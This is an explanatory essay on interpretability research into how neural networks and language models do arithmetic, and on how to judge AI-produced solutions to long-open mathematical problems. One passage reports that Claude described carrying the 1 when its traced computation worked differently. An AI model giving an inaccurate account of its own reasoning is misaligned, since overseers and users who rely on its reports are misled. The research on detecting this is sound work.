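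The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A full turn returns to the starting point, so adding the angles also gives the remainder, just as 370 degrees is the same direction as 10 degrees. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. In one of the network's circles, adding 1 to a number moves its point by 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. After removing whole turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees. These angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is also the angle for 37.

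The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with the formula taught in school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

For this sum, the formula gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, the cosine of 210.3 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 37, is at the same angle as the sum, so it scores 1.

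One circle is not enough to separate 37 from 45, because they are only about 3 degrees apart on it, so 37 scores 1 and 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles with different step sizes, and the numbers fall in different places on each. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five step sizes from its output, and improved slightly when they removed everything else instead. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons (the simple units in its middle layer) with formulas built from sines and cosines, and its accuracy did not change.

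Because the researchers now knew the trigonometric method, they could also follow its development during training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the circles. Over the next 8,000, its answers to those pairs depended increasingly on the circles, but it still did badly on new pairs. It began to succeed on new pairs only when the memorised answers faded. Because it answered the training pairs correctly almost throughout, checking those answers could not have revealed that its method was changing.

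This counts as a rule here because one procedure handles every pair, even though people don't add that way on paper. Other networks may not learn the same procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found a periodic method in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model used the same circuit to add numbers whether they appeared directly or as the values of variables, so the circuit did not depend on one form of question.

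Multiplication with remainders seemed to need a messier method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) described the network in different terms. The paper writes each number as a power of the same base, so that multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore gives 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does. In these terms, the network was again adding on circles. Earlier studies had failed to find a simple rule mainly because they looked for a pattern suited to addition problems.

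### Many partial rules in language models

Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text seem to work differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four of them, including Llama3-8B, on questions such as 226 − 68. Every number was small enough for the model to receive it as a single token.

To find the parts that mattered, the researchers ran the model on one question, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the output of a single part with that part's output for another question, such as 21 + 17. If the model's answer shifted towards the answer to the second question, that part was important. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

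Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even. No single neuron could solve 226 − 68, but together they made 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", each a partial rule that applies to some questions. They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, although they required only about 60% of the questions to overlap for a match.

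They then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on questions that type applied to, and by less on other questions. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The model's developers had saved copies of it throughout training, and switching off the neurons had the same effect in the earlier copies, so the partial rules had not replaced some other method late in training.

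Nikankin and colleagues found that more heuristics applied to the questions the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The researchers had expected wrong answers to occur where too few heuristics applied.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method. Researchers build a replacement model that imitates the original but has parts that are easier to interpret, then follow how each part influences the next. Since the replacement is only an approximation, they also have to test their findings on the original model.

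The researchers found two calculations running side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The answer is 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as people do on paper, which did not match the calculation they had traced.

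The part that handled 6 + 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum. In one, a table of astronomical measurements, a period started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In another, a citation gave volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which points to the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the part for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is strong evidence that the model uses the same part to work out the last digit in different kinds of text.

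Longer sums require carrying from one column to the next. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it must compute the carry from the columns to the right before it has written them. They found that its internal state varied smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1.

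If the model's estimate of the potential is slightly noisy, it should make most of its mistakes when the potential is close to a whole number. In 132 + 234 + 333, the potential for the hundreds column is 0.99, so a small error upwards would turn the carry from 0 into 1 and the answer from 699 into 799. Wen and colleagues found that errors clustered around such values. A tester can therefore use their account to predict which sums the model is likely to get wrong, and can check the prediction without looking inside the model.

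Other studies describe the mechanism differently. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises work in which language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by combining their positions. Position along the helix can represent a number's size, and position around the turn can represent its last digit. This fits well with the rough sum and exact last digit that Claude computes, and neurons that respond to even numbers could be responding to positions on the same helix. These accounts may each describe part of one mechanism, although the models and sums differ.

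Training data may explain why large models did not learn to carry in the ordinary way. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained only on suitably formatted multiplication problems built an explicit representation of the carry. The paper argues that this doesn't contradict the findings about heuristics, because the large models' training data never required systematic carrying.

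### Whether partial rules add up to the rule

Partial rules can combine into a complete one. Suppose a model computes the last digit of a sum and, separately, a rough estimate of the sum. Different whole numbers that end in the same digit are at least 10 apart. So wherever the last digit is right and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the model can get the exact answer by choosing the number nearest its estimate that ends in that digit.

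A set of partial rules is memorised, as are the single-digit sums in column addition, but column addition needs no new facts for larger numbers. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results between 1,150 and 1,180, so the model needs other neurons for those. A set of partial rules can therefore cover a range completely and still fail beyond it.

Freeborn suggests that understanding comes in degrees, and that deep learning systems often have a "fractured" kind, made up of fragments that are each reliable in a limited area. The bag of heuristics fits this description well. A model with such fragments has done more than memorise answers, because each fragment works for many questions, including new ones. But rule-based generalisation, as defined here, requires a single procedure that covers every case in the domain. The two calculations found in Claude could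 together meet that requirement for two-digit sums if they never failed there. Nikankin and colleagues' models did not meet it even for numbers up to 1,000, because their heuristics did not prevent every mistake.

A model that writes out its steps can follow the overall rule for addition and still use heuristics for each single-digit sum. Nikankin and colleagues studied only direct answers from models that receive several digits as one symbol, and they note that models that receive digits separately might work differently.

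### Information that a model holds but may not use

Much of the evidence above comes from probes. A successful probe shows only that a piece of information can be recovered from the model's internal numbers, which may tell us little about what the model will answer. Wen and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B wrote a wrong digit, their probes could often still recover the correct one from the same internal state. They used this to correct some of the mistakes with a tool they had added, but the model itself had not made good use of the information.

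Vafa and colleagues raise the related problem that several different descriptions of the state may be recoverable from the same model, and a probe cannot show which one the model uses. This problem also affects Liu and colleagues' orbit models, where force and the shape of the ellipse were both fairly easy to recover from each model. The higher R² suggests which one a model used but does not prove it.

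Periodic patterns can be misleading in a similar way. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that many models represent numbers with patterns that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The same patterns appeared even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained three networks on identical text and used linear probes to try to recover each number's last digit, which is its remainder after division by 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer and 78 for a newer recurrent network. It did no better than chance for an LSTM, although the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

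Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including Nanda and colleagues', for inferring too much from such patterns. The criticism is fair to a study that relies only on the patterns, but Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies and found that the network then failed.

A probe can also miss information that the model holds in a form the probe cannot read. This happened with multiplication until researchers tried the right description. Liu and colleagues note that a researcher has to know in advance what to look for.

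To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. The simplest way is to switch off a part of the model, but the result can mislead. The answer may stay the same because other parts do the same job. This is one reason why accuracy fell by only 29 points when Nikankin and colleagues removed one type of heuristic. The answer may also get worse only because the change has put the model into a state that never normally occurs. Researchers can help rule this out by comparing the effect with that of switching off the same number of other parts.

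The most convincing changes to a model's internals produce a specific new answer that the researchers predicted beforehand. Many kinds of damage could have stopped Claude from predicting 1995, but very few would have made it predict 1998.

These checks require access to the model's internal numbers, or at least permission to fine-tune it, and the developers of the strongest models usually allow outsiders neither. Vafa and colleagues faced this limit with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they gave each model a prompt containing 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so a model that had learned Newton's law might still have failed to apply it.

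## Judging results that nobody had reached before

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A model can't have copied a solution that nobody had written, so these results rule out plain recall without anyone having to search the training data. Whether they rule out anything more depends on how the systems found the solutions.

Sometimes a problem is considered open only because specialists have missed a paper that solves it. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found the solutions in published work. The problems below were so well known that specialists are very unlikely to have missed an earlier solution.

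### Counting the settings that obey every rule

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list, where each rule names at most three switches. One rule might require that switch 4 be on or switch 7 be off. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

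OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. Leaving C aside, the factor that multiplies n is 0.71 for a million switches and 0.36 for 10^100. It eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false.

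*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the algorithm using an example with three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, one can't count the two parts separately and multiply. The algorithm therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, which turns the count into 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits into two small counts, and 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so following the line back to T = 0 gives 5, the answer to the original problem. With more switches the line becomes a curve, which the algorithm reconstructs from several values of T at which the problem nearly splits.

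Many of these tools were old. Dias and Lima trace counting with polynomials back to Leslie Valiant. Earlier researchers had shown how to break a problem with many rules into many problems with few rules each, and Radu Curticapean had used a form of polynomial reconstruction to prove that some counting problems are hard. The new part seems to be the adjustable mixture, together with a construction that keeps three computational demands low at once. Smaller groups of switches take less computation to count, but they require more information about one another, and reducing that information means computing more slopes. Dias and Lima call this construction the technical heart of the proof.

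Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) cites 92 works, on subjects ranging from satisfiability to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. This range suggests that the paper draws on ideas from distant fields, although a bibliography doesn't show what each work contributed.

Simpler proofs followed quickly once the result was known. Fortnow lists two from the same week, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later. Existing methods were evidently enough to solve the problem, yet nobody had done so in 27 years.

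The model could not have discovered that the algorithm was faster by trying it on examples. Only a proof can establish the advantage, because it appears only on problems too large for anyone to test. Dias and Lima worked out the constants in OpenAI's sharpest proof, which covers problems with a limited number of clauses per variable, and found that it guarantees no gain over trying every setting on any problem small enough to write down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that a broad type of algorithm, including Anthropic's, gains nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

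### Long walks and coloured planes

A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its flat sides are called facets. A cube has three dimensions and six facets, and a path of at most three edges connects any two of its corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the number of edges needed to connect any two corners of a polytope never exceeds the number of facets minus the dimension, which for the cube is 6 − 3 = 3.

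Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a polytope in 43 dimensions. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Santos's approach exceeds Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in the number of facets and the dimension always limits the length of the walk, a question known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It matters for the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programmes, because the textbook version walks from corner to corner. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture.

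OpenAI's disproof, released in November 2026, constructs polytopes whose longest walks grow faster than any fixed power of the number of facets. Huiberts explains that this holds even if each step may cross a face of several dimensions instead of a single edge. According to an AI's reading of the proof, quoted by Huiberts, the smallest of these polytopes has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody could have found it by listing examples.

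Refuting a limit by building a polytope was a known strategy. Santos's example also gives an infinite family, since one can multiply polytopes (for example, a square times a line segment gives a cube). But multiplying adds the walks together and the limits together, so the walks still exceed the limits by only 5%, which never breaks a polynomial limit. The new family needed a way to make that excess grow.

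A third result separates the known idea from the new one more clearly. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that for nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours were too few. When OpenAI showed that five were also too few, Gasarch assumed that a clever search had found a larger network.

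The proof instead used measurable colourings, which mathematicians had already studied. In these, each colour covers a region with a well-defined area. OpenAI's model proved that any valid colouring with five colours would yield one of a weaker measurable kind, and that no five-colour colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch says the step from measurable colourings to all colourings is new.

### What a new combination is evidence of

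These proofs recombine known methods, as does most human mathematics, and every proof consists of familiar kinds of logical step. A combination can still lie outside the training data when all its parts are inside, as in the tests that withhold blue circles. Open problems are a harder version of those tests because nobody tells the solver which parts to use. If a field has 1,000 known techniques, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five of them, and nearly all are useless. Ma and Anand's small models had great trouble finding the right two operations for a coloured grid.

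Some of the results also contradict what the training data would have suggested. Researchers had derived hundreds of results from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a model that imitated the literature would have treated it as true. Another example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Aaronson had not expected it to be much easier to prove any value above 2 than to prove that P and NP differ, perhaps the most famous problem in computer science. These cases resemble the altered riddles, where the familiar answer is wrong. However, a system that tries to prove and disprove every conjecture would also sometimes contradict the consensus.

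Refuting a hypothesis can affect the field less than the headlines suggest. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results based on the refuted hypothesis still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. But a proof can be very hard to find even if its consequences are modest.

### Why the proof does not reveal the method

A correct proof is correct however the model found it. The model may have understood why the method works, or carried a technique from one field to another by relational analogy. It may also have chosen each step for its resemblance to a step in an earlier proof, discarded the attempts that failed, and kept the one that passed a check. In that last case, the ideas would have come from similarity to earlier proofs, and the check would have ensured that the result was correct.

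The length of the search gives a little information. Anthropic reports that its model found the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million output tokens and no human input. If a full write-up takes 50,000 tokens, 14 million is enough for 280, far too few to try combinations blindly. The model must have had a good sense of which ideas were promising. That sense could come from resemblance to earlier proofs or from a grasp of the problem, and we can't tell which from the token count.

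We also cannot infer the method from the published text, because Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation before publication. Even experts may struggle to follow less polished proofs. After OpenAI released 372 results on October 6, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, found its proof unclear and full of references to earlier work. Huiberts believed the Hirsch disproof before reading it, because it had passed the proof checker Lean. Passing that check is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it gives no information about how the model arrived at it.

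Outsiders also lack the facts that would help most. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose how much computing the result took, what it asked the model to do, or how far people steered it. The number of failed attempts matters too. A model that solves 372 problems out of 400 is far more reliable than one that solves 372 out of 400,000, even though neither could have copied a proof that did not exist. Developers may also train models on large numbers of proofs that earlier models generated. A result that is new to human mathematics is then closer to the model's training data than to the published literature.

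Follow-up questions can test what the model learned from its own proof. For example, a tester could ask whether the 3-SAT algorithm speeds up the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. Fortnow explains that it does not, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* identifies another hypothesis that is refuted along with the first, although neither company's paper mentions it. A model that understood the method should be able to work out both where it stops working and what else follows from it. The tester has to ask these questions before the answers enter the training data.

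### Calculations that nobody had published

Famous open problems are hard to use in a controlled test because there are too few of them and their solvers are too secretive. Unpublished problems with known answers are easier to use. Suppose physicists pick 50 calculations from their own research, keep the questions and answers private, and give the questions to a model, which gets 49 right.

If the model disagreed with a physicist's solution and turned out to be right, that would be unusually good evidence that it hadn't seen the solution, since otherwise it would probably have repeated the mistake. But correcting solutions this way can slightly inflate the model's score, because markers recheck a solution when the model disagrees with it, but nobody notices when the model and the physicist make the same mistake.

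A test like this needs well-defined problems, so someone has already decided what to calculate and made sure that there is an answer. A high score would show that the model can carry out expert calculations on new cases, but not that it would have thought of the questions. Similar calculations may also have been published, and because the model failed only one problem, the physicists could hardly check whether it is less accurate on problems that are less like published work. Harder problems would be more informative, even if the score were much lower.

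### Models that stop at a date

Another way to control what a model has seen is to train it only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed giving a model only what people knew in 1911 and asking it to derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of the material was available by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and argued in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law predicts. A model that passed the test would therefore also have combined known parts. The advantage over today's open problems is that the tester knows the answer and controls the training data, and so can, for instance,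 retrain the model without Riemann's geometry and see what changes.

Some models of this kind exist, but they are small. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, using 80 billion tokens of text. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They showed it a few short programs in Python, which appeared about sixty years after its cutoff, and asked it to write others. It managed only very simple ones. In one case it correctly turned a program that encodes messages into one that decodes them, but the only change was from a plus sign to a minus.

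Both models are far too weak for the 1911 test, partly because so little old text survives in usable form. Current models learn from trillions of words, and scans of old books contain many errors. A 1911 model may fail only because it has learned too little physics or mathematics. Training a second model on the same amount of modern text would help show how much of the failure comes from the shortage of data.

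Later text can also leak into the training data, because old books are reprinted with modern introductions and libraries record some dates wrongly. Despite its cutoff, talkie could give some details of the Second World War. A single paragraph about curved spacetime could spoil the 1911 test. The final training that turns a raw model into a chatbot could also spoil it, if that training uses conversations generated by a modern model.

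The question can give away the answer. Asking for "a theory in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime" supplies the central idea. Even asking for a new theory of gravity that explains Mercury's orbit implies that Newton's law is at fault, whereas many astronomers in 1911 suspected unseen matter near the sun. Testers who know general relativity may also recognise it in one vague answer out of thousands and ignore the rest. Testers should therefore fix the question and the marking scheme in advance, and have the model choose its best answer.

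A model could fail Hassabis's test with a sensible answer. In 1912 Gunnar Nordström proposed a different theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, and it took further work and observations to rule it out. A model that arrived at Nordström's theory would fail despite having gone well beyond its training data. A test based on one famous discovery also gives only a single result. Testing the model on a set of smaller discoveries from the following twenty years, mixed with proposals that later proved false, would show whether it can tell good ideas from bad ones as well as produce them.
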